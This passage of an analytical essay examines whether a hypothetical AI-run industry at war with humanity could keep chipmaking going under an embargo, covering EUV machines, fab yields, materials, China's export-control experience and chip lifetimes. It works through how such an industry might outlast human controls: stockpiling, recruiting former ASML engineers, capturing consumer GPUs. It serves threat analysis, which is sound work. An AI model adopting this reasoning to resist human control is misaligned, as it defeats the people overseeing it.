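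An AI-run industry growing at 0.59 a year, Binder's slower estimate, would become almost six times as large in the three years it took the world's stock of EUV machines to double. If the industry started small, ASML could supply it for a while, because the industry could outbid other customers for a growing share of the machines. Eventually, though, it would be buying all of them, and after that its supply could grow only as fast as ASML's output.

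Chipmakers can also get more from machines they already own by upgrading them. In an interview published with its July results, ASML (2026) said that many of its upgrades are now largely software and take the machine out of use only briefly. An embargo would stop these upgrades, along with spare parts and visits from ASML's technicians.

### Building the factory and getting it to work

Patel says leading-edge chip factories take two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has built a data centre in eight months. The Samsung engineer gives two to four years and a cost of $10–25 billion, somewhat less than dnhkng's estimate. The air inside must be almost free of dust, with at most 10 to 100 particles of half a micron or larger per cubic foot. Most of the cost is for the hundreds or thousands of specialised machines inside. Besides EUV machines, these include machines that deposit thin films,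 etch them, implant atoms, polish surfaces or look for defects. An industry denied all chipmaking equipment would have to copy those as well.

The factory then has to reach a good yield, which is the share of its chips that work. A common rough model assumes that defects land at random, so the yield is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of a chip and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A phone chip might cover 1 square centimetre, while a large AI chip covers about 8. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of the phone chips would work but fewer than 2% of the AI chips. Reducing the defects to 0.1 would raise the yields to 90% and 45%. In practice AI chips do better than this, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. Still, a new chipmaker could turn out passable phone chips long before it could make many AI processors.

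Finding the cause of the defects is slow. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and the Samsung engineer notes that a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. A complete run can take several months. If each took three months, a factory could run only four experiments a year that each built on the previous result. Engineers save time by testing many variations at once and by running short sequences of steps separately, but some faults show up only in finished chips or at full production speed. The engineer says leading-edge factories have historically needed one to two years to get through this stage.

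AI could help a great deal with the analysis by comparing records from every machine, suggesting causes and planning the next set of tests. The engineer doubts that simulation could replace the tests, because nobody fully understands how the steps interact and the sensors may not record the signal that matters. A much better AI might learn more from each run and need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for the factory to finish a wafer before inspecting the result.

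If construction takes two to three years and raising the yield takes one to two more, a new leading-edge factory would take three to five years. This assumes the industry already has the machines. If it had to develop its own, it could do so during construction, but it couldn't start raising the yield until the machines worked. Robots working day and night might finish the building sooner, but they would save less time on wafer runs, because chip factories already run around the clock and move wafers automatically.

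Much of what a chipmaker learns in these years never gets written down. Intel long had a policy of copying its factories exactly, including small details of the equipment and pipework, because its engineers couldn't be sure which details mattered. Experience with earlier processes doesn't guarantee success with the next one. Intel had been among the world's best chipmakers for decades, but its 10-nanometre process, planned for around 2016, didn't reach high-volume production until 2019.

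Unwritten knowledge spreads faster when the people who have it move. TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021, brought experienced staff from Taiwan to help, and started volume production in late 2024 with a process that already worked in Taiwan. An AI-run industry might have a big advantage if its AIs had spent years running someone else's chip factories before the conflict, because they would have seen the failures as well as the instructions. If it had only technical documents, it would have to find out for itself which details Intel had been right to copy. The same applies to building EUV machines, but the industry would probably know less about that, because an operator learns little about how Zeiss makes the mirrors from running the machine.

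### Gases, chemicals and quartz

A working factory also needs a steady supply of very pure materials. Several accidents and disputes have interrupted these supplies, but chipmakers have generally coped well.

In July 2019, Japan, which made most of the world's advanced photoresist, began requiring individual licences to export photoresists and two other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running. Japan approved some shipments within weeks, Samsung reportedly bought some photoresist from Belgium, and South Korean firms learned to make more of the hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers use for cleaning and etching. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. It never cut off sales completely, so the dispute doesn't show what a full cutoff would have done. Photoresist would probably be the hardest of these materials to replace, since each process depends on a particular recipe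 and chipmakers have to test any substitute on real wafers.

Neon supplies are easier to replace. The gas fills the lasers of DUV machines, which print most of the layers even on a 3-nanometre wafer, so even a factory with plenty of EUV machines needs it. Two Ukrainian companies supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon until Russia's invasion in 2022 forced them to stop. Prices soared, but chipmakers used their stocks, recycled gas and found other suppliers. By October that year, the memory maker SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from South Korean production. Companies extract neon from air, usually at large steelworks, so an AI-run industry that made its own steel could probably make its own neon.

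Hurricane Helene briefly stopped the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, in September 2024. They produce most of the purest natural quartz, which goes into the crucibles where manufacturers melt silicon for wafers. One of the two mining companies restarted within about two weeks, before a shortage could spread to the chip factories, so the stoppage was too short to show what an embargo would do. Manufacturers can make very pure quartz synthetically, though it costs more.

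Helium is a better test because the shortage has lasted months and no factory can make the gas from something else. Chip factories use it to cool wafers and detect leaks. Companies extract it from a few natural gas fields, and it is hard to stockpile because liquid helium starts boiling away after several weeks in its shipping container. Qatar, one of the largest producers, ships its helium through the Strait of Hormuz, so the strait's closure in 2026 stopped those exports. East Asian buyers switched to American suppliers. Chipmakers don't seem to have lost much confidence, since in October they were still raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need from ASML, according to Xinhua.

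In all four cases, when one country refused to sell or couldn't deliver, the buyer could turn to another, and friendly governments wanted the chip factories to stay open. An AI-run industry at war with most of humanity couldn't count on either. A cutoff would hurt it less if it controlled a gas field that contained helium, and more if it had never made photoresist. Withholding consumables would matter most after the industry had got some chip factories working.

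### Would AI speed this up?

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how chip production might speed up its own growth. Robots would mine the materials, build chip factories and run them. The extra chips would train better AI, which would design robots that build chip factories faster. How quickly this could happen depends on whether the delays in chipmaking come mostly from a lack of skilled labour or from physical processes that take the same time whoever does the work.

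The Samsung engineer thinks physical processes matter more. The industry association SEMI expects capacity for advanced chips to grow by 14% a year. The engineer estimates that an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise this to only about 17 or 18% over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots also became available tomorrow. Output would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

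The engineer's reasons are that ASML and its suppliers would still need time to build machines, factories would still have to run test wafers, and concrete would still need about a month to reach full strength. Robots would also add little inside leading-edge factories, which are already automated apart from maintenance and repair, and people can learn the technicians' jobs in a couple of months to two years. *considerations on transformative ai and explosive growth* describes chipmaking as about as mature as any industry in the scale and optimisation of its production, which gives the engineer some indirect support because easy improvements may be rare.

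The engineer is fairly confident about these obstacles but calls the final figure a guess. It comes from multiplying 14% by 1.2 and 1.3, for a 20–30% improvement that the post doesn't derive from the obstacles. The post gives ASML's output as 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure must be right, since ASML sold only 67 new lithography machines of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026.

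The starting figure of 14% may be too low. Under ASML's plans, the number of EUV machines in use would grow by about 25% a year, even without the AI help the engineer imagines. Chip output might grow more slowly, because newer chips need more EUV passes and memory makers are moving some work from DUV to EUV machines. But strong demand alone has already made suppliers expand faster than many people expected, which suggests the 14% reflected the sales companies expected more than physical limits on production.

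The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML hopes to reach only 110 or somewhat more in that time. A rise of about 70% is impressive for such a complicated machine, but far too slow for an industry that doubles every year.

A bigger problem with the argument about physical delays is that many of them can overlap. Waiting for concrete to set delays a factory by a month, but a builder can pour a hundred foundations at once. Such delays hold up the first new factories and matter less once a steady stream is under way. They are a good reason to expect little change within three years, which is all the engineer claims, but a weaker reason to expect slow growth after ten. The engineer also considers robots mainly as technicians in chip factories. Robots might help more in the workshops that supply ASML, where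 the shortage of specialised workers is worse.

Binder, posting as djbinder, raised doubts about a chip bottleneck in reply to a different critic. Those doubts concern an economy already arranged to grow as fast as possible, while the engineer is writing about growth from today's economy, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

Binder claims that expanding the chip sector would make up for long lead times. To test this, suppose chip factories take three years to build and the industry grows at 0.59 a year. In three years it will need 5.9 times its current chip capacity, so it must already be building factories with 4.9 times the capacity of those in use. If the finished factories make up 1% of its capital, the unfinished ones would add at most another 5%, which is affordable. With a five-year lead time, the unfinished factories would have 18 times the capacity of the finished ones, and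 the expense would start to become a burden.

So Binder is probably right that an industry could pay for long lead times. But the unfinished factories would need EUV machines, and the supply of those machines would have to grow by about 80% a year to keep up. An industry could try to expand production at that rate if it owned ASML or had built an equivalent, but ordering more machines wouldn't help if ASML refused to supply it.

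Binder argues more convincingly that the industry might need only a few machines to get started. Patel calculates that ten EUV machines could make enough AI chips each year to draw almost 3 gigawatts. Binder assumes that a server drawing about 12 kilowatts can do the thinking of about 130 workers. If so, a year's chips could do the thinking of roughly 30 million workers, ignoring the power used for cooling. The true number could be far higher or lower, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of thousands. But Cotra guesses that the number of people who keep today's AI running is also in the tens of millions. On these assumptions, an industry with ten working machines and the parts to maintain them could add that many artificial workers every year. Even if it never matched ASML's output, it might have enough chips to keep running its mines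 and factories and trying to build more EUV machines.

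## What has denying chip tools to China shown?

China is the closest real example of a large industrial power being cut off from advanced chipmaking. It produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, its government has spent heavily on chips, and it has had years to find substitutes. But the countries imposing controls did so in stages, left many goods out and sometimes changed their minds. China's experience therefore shows the effects of a partial embargo, and a complete one might work quite differently.

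### What China could still buy

American officials began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The Dutch government has withheld an export licence since 2019, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, as Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* notes. In 2020 the United States also stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips.

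The American controls of October 2022 went much further, restricting exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to all of China. The Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023 with limits on exports of some of their own chipmaking machines. In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data quickly. China has responded with export controls on its metals.

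Policy on finished chips has been less steady. In January 2026 the United States began considering individual applications to sell China the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). By May, officials had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but their records listed the chips as not shipped (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July and that officials in both Beijing and Washington were scrutinising them. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped, without explaining why.

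Assuming each chip cost $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 of them in that one quarter. Together they would have had more than a third of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei makes in an average quarter this year.

ASML can still sell China many of its DUV machines and service those it has already delivered. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would end most of this trade. It covers immersion DUV machines and support for machines already in China, and gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*, 2026). Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). In early December the Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm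 jurisdiction*, 2026). Congress is still negotiating over the bill.

China's experience is therefore much more informative about losing new machines than about losing spare parts. American equipment firms withdrew their engineers from some advanced Chinese factories in 2022, but nobody has yet tried to make all of the country's lithography machines wear out.

### Printing fine lines with older machines

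SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, prints its finest patterns with immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. For evenly spaced lines, the narrowest a machine can print in one exposure is

R = 0.25 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so its limit is about 36 nanometres. For a standard EUV machine, with 13.5 nanometres and 0.33, the limit is about 10.

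A chipmaker can get below the limit by exposing the same layer more than once. For example, it can print every other line, etch those, and then print the missing lines in the gaps. The method is called multipatterning, and chipmakers outside China used it for years before EUV was ready. It takes more time on the machines, and each set of lines has to land exactly between the others.

Using repeated DUV exposures in place of EUV adds manufacturing steps and can ruin more chips. Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers and each needs four DUV exposures instead of one EUV exposure. The factory then makes 40 passes instead of 10. If each of the 30 extra passes ruins 1% of the chips, the factory loses about a quarter of its output. These numbers are only an illustration, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields.

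Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. It expects SMIC to reach at most the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade. TSMC was making 5-nanometre phone chips for Huawei in 2020, before the American ban took effect. By that measure, the controls have set Huawei back at least six years.

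Poor yields also seem to have led Huawei to use smaller processor dies (single pieces of silicon). Its best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably because Huawei now depends more on SMIC. In the simple yield model, with 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei would get more working silicon from each wafer but a less powerful chip than it could have built at TSMC.

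### Stockpiles and Chinese-made tools

China bought chipmaking machines while it still could. In the first three quarters of 2024 it accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales. It now provides about 20% of the company's revenue, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The machines China has bought will print chips for many years if someone maintains them.

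Stockpiled memory gave China a shorter reprieve. Chinese firms collected more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the controls of December 2024. Epoch AI says that is enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects the stacks to run out this year. Many of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips also contained processor dies made by TSMC, so for a while Huawei's output partly reflected how much it had obtained from abroad.

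Chinese toolmakers have done well with machines that etch wafers or deposit thin films, but not with lithography. They make about five lithography machines a year, while ASML makes 130 immersion machines, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Their first immersion DUV machines only entered production this summer (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). An industry can evidently replace most of the machines in a chip factory and still depend on outsiders for the one that limits what it can produce.

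### How far the EUV prototype has come

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to TrendForce's summary of the story (2025), the team finished it in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

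Reports from this autumn suggest that China is working steadily on EUV lithography but has made no sudden leap. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90% of its parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main problems. The sources in ASML's current machines produce roughly 500 watts. If speed rose in proportion to power, a machine that exposes 230 wafers an hour with ASML's source would expose about seven with the Chinese one. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) came to a similar conclusion later that month, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made EUV machines to matter until after 2030.

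China would also need time to go from making a first chip to producing chips in volume. ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers began large-scale production with the technology only in 2019. China should be quicker because it knows the method works and roughly how, but it still has to make the machines reliable enough to run day and night.

Counting from 2019, China would take nine to eleven years to make its first EUV chips, and longer to make many. This fits the lower end of dnhkng's estimate of 10 to 20 years of dependence. China's timeline, though, is a poor measure of how fast anyone could make EUV chips. Chinese scientists had worked on EUV before 2019, so the true time is longer. But until 2022 Chinese companies could still buy the best AI chips from Nvidia, so they had little reason to rush.

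The project also had help from former ASML engineers, which an embargo is meant to prevent. Huawei has recruited them since at least 2020, including a former head of light source technology, according to Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. One of Reuters' sources said the prototype would have been impossible without them.

### How much computing power China makes

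Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are weaker, so their combined computing power equals that of only 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Huawei's total is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, though the uncertainty range extends to about 6% (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the controls, puts Huawei's output at 1–2% of American production.

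Lithography isn't even the tightest constraint at the moment. Epoch AI attributes the low number of chips mainly to a shortage of HBM, and works out where the memory in this year's chips comes from:

| Memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| HBM from the old Samsung stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

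About a third of the chips need memory that Huawei could no longer buy legally. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output will stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Production is growing fast despite that low percentage. Each of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM has about half the power of an H100, so together they amount to 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects just under a million by 2028, which would mean doubling about every eight months. Huawei's share would stay tiny because it started so low and because Nvidia is growing too. As memory becomes less scarce, the weakness of the chips themselves, which is due to lithography, will hold Huawei back more. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, well below what Nvidia makes now.

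Data centres give a rough check on these figures. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimate the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On its page about the site, *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

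One site isn't enough to measure China's total computing power, because China could spread its chips across more places. Horinger also runs almost entirely on 910C chips, and TSMC made many of the dies for that model, so if anything, the 7% figure overstates what China could have built alone.

China's use of its chips looks more impressive. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. In a two-hour sample, each reply came at about 138 tokens (word fragments) a second, which is fast. Most of the input had been cached, so the system reused earlier work and had less to compute. DeepSeek didn't say what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips.

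Running a finished model is also easier than training one. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese hardware may be catching up in training too. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards that has been running since the summer and could meet 5–10% of the country's demand for AI output.

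### Smuggling

Smuggled chips add to the supply China makes itself. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who research export controls, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They expect smuggling to become China's main source of AI computing power, according to City Journal. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* describes a single smuggling case, announced by the US Justice Department in 2026, worth $2.5 billion. That is slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best recent quarter.

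Grunewald and Fist's estimate has a wide range because successful smugglers leave few records. Smuggling is attractive because American chips perform better, are more plentiful and have more mature software than the chips Chinese companies can buy legally, as IAPS, a research institute, points out. Chips are also small and valuable, and they work without their maker's help, whereas an EUV machine needs ASML's technicians to assemble it. Nobody has reported a smuggled EUV machine.

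Smuggling has limits even for chip parts. Epoch AI imagines Huawei smuggling ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese factories supply it. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Huawei would still make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Did the controls slow China or push it to catch up?

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in chip output. Feith (2026), a former US official, told a Senate committee in June that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their plans. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The article overstates the gap when it says that Huawei would still make less than half as much as Nvidia after a hundredfold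 increase in production by 2027. On Epoch AI's figures, a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire output this year.

The controls don't explain the whole gap. Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese AI companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Nvidia would probably be ahead of Huawei even without the controls, as it is ahead of every American rival.

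Critics say the controls create the competitor they are supposed to hold back. ASML has made this argument against the MATCH Act, though it has sales to protect. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) recounts a related case that Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang made for staying in the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that Chinese companies have already learned from scarcity to use their chips more cleverly, and that Beijing is determined to secure its own supply.

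There is good evidence that the export controls have encouraged China to develop its own chips and chip tools. Chinese factories that once preferred foreign tools now have a reason to try local ones, and DeepSeek would have had little reason to work on Ascend chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, well before the controls, so they probably sped up an effort that was coming anyway.

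Both sides can be right, because the controls have clearly reduced China's computing power in the 2020s but may increase it in the 2030s. That could be a good trade for a government that hopes to win a race within a few years. The argument about self-reliance is also much weaker in a war, because an AI-run industry that expected to fight its suppliers would want its own chip factories even before any embargo.

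### Where an AI-run industry would differ

An AI-run industry at war with all its suppliers would lose a fallback that China had. When SMIC was denied EUV machines, it worked its DUV machines harder, and most of those machines and their spare parts came from ASML. China could also keep buying many chemicals and components from Japan, Europe and the United States. Unless the AI-run industry already owned a working chip factory and could maintain it, it might produce much less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

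An AI-run industry might also find it harder to recruit people like ASML's former engineers. Some might join for the money, but far fewer than would work for a country where they had family and a future. AIs that had already worked inside ASML or Zeiss could make up for this, perhaps completely.

Faster research would help with some of China's problems more than others. Adapting software to unfamiliar chips is office work, and an AI-run industry should be very good at it. DeepSeek's results suggest how much such work can achieve. Raising a light source from 15 watts to 500 takes both better designs, which AI could supply, and a long series of physical tests.

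China also had plenty of warning. Each new round of controls made the next one easier to predict, and Chinese companies stockpiled in time. Cutting off an AI-run industry would work better if it were done suddenly, before the industry had stored several years' supply of memory chips.

A small share of the world's chip output may still be enough to run an industry. If Binder's 12-kilowatt server holds eight chips as powerful as an H100, the chips Huawei makes this year could do the mental work of about 14 million workers. The United States limits China's chips to stay ahead of China. People fighting an AI-run industry would need to keep it from running its mines and factories at all, and the controls on China haven't come close to doing that.

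## How long could it run on the chips it already has?

An embargo on new chips would leave an AI-run industry with every processor it already owned. The embargo's effect would depend on how much work those processors could direct and how soon they would fail.

### How many workers the chips could replace

Binder estimates that a 12-kilowatt server can do the thinking of about 130 workers. The estimate starts from a 2020 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match a human brain. Binder assumes that a server with eight GPUs can do 30 times that. The server runs all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, which gives 30 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000, or about 130.

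Estimates from early 2026 put the world's AI hardware at about 20 gigawatts, enough to run 1.7 million such servers, which would replace about 220 million workers. Epoch AI has since estimated that running every AI chip the largest makers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. That much power would run 2.5 million servers and replace 325 million workers, about twice the American workforce.

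Counting computing power directly gives a lower estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total in January at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Each H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they could replace about 130 million workers. This estimate is probably more accurate for January, because Binder's server is more efficient than many of those in use. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would be enough to replace about 340 million workers by now. So 325 million is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026, if the chips run at their rated speed.

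Chips usually run below their theoretical speed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster achieved about 38% of its theoretical speed, according to TrendForce. At that rate, the estimate of 325 million workers would fall to about 120 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, its totals also include some chips not yet installed and some already retired.

All these corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a factor of 10,000. The table applies this range to the 325 million figure and also shows the results if the AI side of a conflict held only a tenth of the chips.

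| Operations a second needed to match a brain | Workers replaced by the whole stock | Workers replaced by a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 33 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 325 million | 33 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 3.3 million | 330,000 |

OpenAI alone used roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, when it had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at that point, Epoch AI estimates, and nearly three-quarters of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The number of chips an AI-run industry kept would therefore depend heavily on what happened at a few companies in one country.

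Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running, which suggests roughly how many artificial workers would be needed. If each used as much computation as Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, a tenth of the existing chips might be enough. At the top of his range, all of them would fall well short. Binder thinks the central estimate is higher than AI would need, because AI built for one task often uses far less computation than a brain does. That is surely true of a machine that welds the same seam all day, but less obviously true of AI that has to work out why a new chip factory keeps producing faulty wafers.

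### How fast the chips fail

The best-known evidence on failures also comes from Meta's training run. In 54 days the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a GPU, the cluster would have lost GPUs at a rate of about 9% a year.

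But many interrupted GPUs work again after a restart. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous review of the published evidence, estimates that 2.5% to 6% of GPUs fail permanently each year, with a central estimate of 4%. An anonymous review is weak evidence, but the few long-run cases are consistent with it. Goedecke, a software engineer who has collected such cases, mentions a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year, though the source is a comment on an internet forum.

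The table shows what share of the chips would still work if none were replaced. If a fraction f of them fails each year, the share left after t years is (1 − f)ᵗ. The last row is a guess at what would happen if chips started to wear out after five years.

| Permanent failures a year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 93% | 88% | 78% |
| 4% | 88% | 82% | 66% |
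| 6% | 83% | 73% | 54% |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 4% for five years, then 15% | 88% | 82% | 36% |

The ten-year column is the least certain, because hardly anyone has run data-centre GPUs for that long. Epoch AI thinks a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years, and AI Impacts said five to seven. Both estimates seem much more pessimistic than the table, but companies often retire chips that still work because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Goedecke gives examples of chips that outlasted those estimates. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The Summit supercomputer in Tennessee ran more than 27,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2018 to 2024.

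Prices also suggest that owners keep old chips when new ones are scarce. Patel calculates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. By March, some AI companies were paying up to $2.40 an hour to rent two-year-old H100s for another two or three years. An industry under embargo would have even more reason to look after its chips, and could run them cooler and slower, keep out dust, and rebuild working servers from the parts of broken ones. Its chips would also be fairly new. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power will always be less than two years old.

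Growth would use up the industry's spare chips much faster than breakdowns would. Suppose the industry holds the whole stock of chips, needs the thinking of 30 million workers at the start, and grows at Binder's slower rate of 0.59 a year. It would run short after 4.0 years if no chips failed, 3.8 years if 4% failed each year, and 3.5 years if 9% did. If it held only a tenth of the chips, it would run short within two months.

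### Getting more from each chip

Better software could postpone that shortage, perhaps indefinitely. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared what AI models cost to run at a given level of benchmark performance. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they estimated that algorithms alone were making models about three times as efficient each year. The industry in the example needs each surviving chip to do about 1.9 times as much work every year, so it would never run out of computing capacity if efficiency kept improving at that rate.

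Patel gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is far better than GPT-4 but uses fewer of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each word. An H100 chip can therefore produce more text with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4. The owner of an old chip gets this improvement by loading new software.

Such progress might slow under an embargo. AI companies find better algorithms by running experiments, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that these experiments take many times as much computing power as the final training of a model. An industry short of chips would have to divide them between running factories and doing research. Gundlach and other colleagues found, in a separate 2025 paper on training, that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If the largest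 possible training run stopped growing, some of those gains might stop too. Still, progress at half the usual speed, or about 1.7-fold a year, would nearly keep up with the industry in the example.

Robots could also use only small models on board. Patel expects a large model in a data centre to do the planning and send each robot instructions one to ten times a second. The robot's own model would handle details such as how hard to grip a cup. This saves chips because a data centre can process requests from many robots together, while a powerful chip inside one robot sits idle whenever the robot does. But the robots would then need a fast, reliable connection, which an enemy could jam or cut. Patel also points out that robots run on batteries and so need efficient leading-edge chips, which would otherwise go to data centres.

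Consumer goods hold a lot of computing power. A mid-range gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 3060 can do about a twentieth of an H100's operations, so 100 million of them could in theory do as much as 5 million H100s. They would be much less useful than that for large models, which are split across many chips and so need fast links between them. DeepSeek, for example, has used 160 GPUs to run one model. According to Patel, data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. The links between gaming cards in ordinary computers are slower still. These cards would suit models small enough to fit on one card, the kind a robot might carry. But people own most of them, so an AI-run industry would have to buy them before the conflict or capture them during it.

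It could also make new chips with an older process, as China does. Patel argues that comparing arithmetic speed misses most of the difference between older and newer chips. The A100, made with a 7-nanometre process, is only about three times slower than a much newer chip on one common type of arithmetic. But an older process also fits less computing onto each chip, so more of the data has to travel between chips, where it moves slowly. When running DeepSeek's model at about 100 tokens a second, Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform the previous generation by around 20 times, although their arithmetic is only two or three times faster.

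But that example partly supports the interviewer. Patel notes that Nvidia makes both generations with the same class of process, so most of the 20-fold gain came from better design and networking. An AI-run industry with good engineers could copy some of those improvements using older machines. Its chips would use more power and space, but that wouldn't matter much if it had plenty of electricity and land. The industry would still need a factory and DUV machines. Nikon and Canon make some older kinds of lithography machine, so ASML wouldn't be the only possible source.

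### Memory

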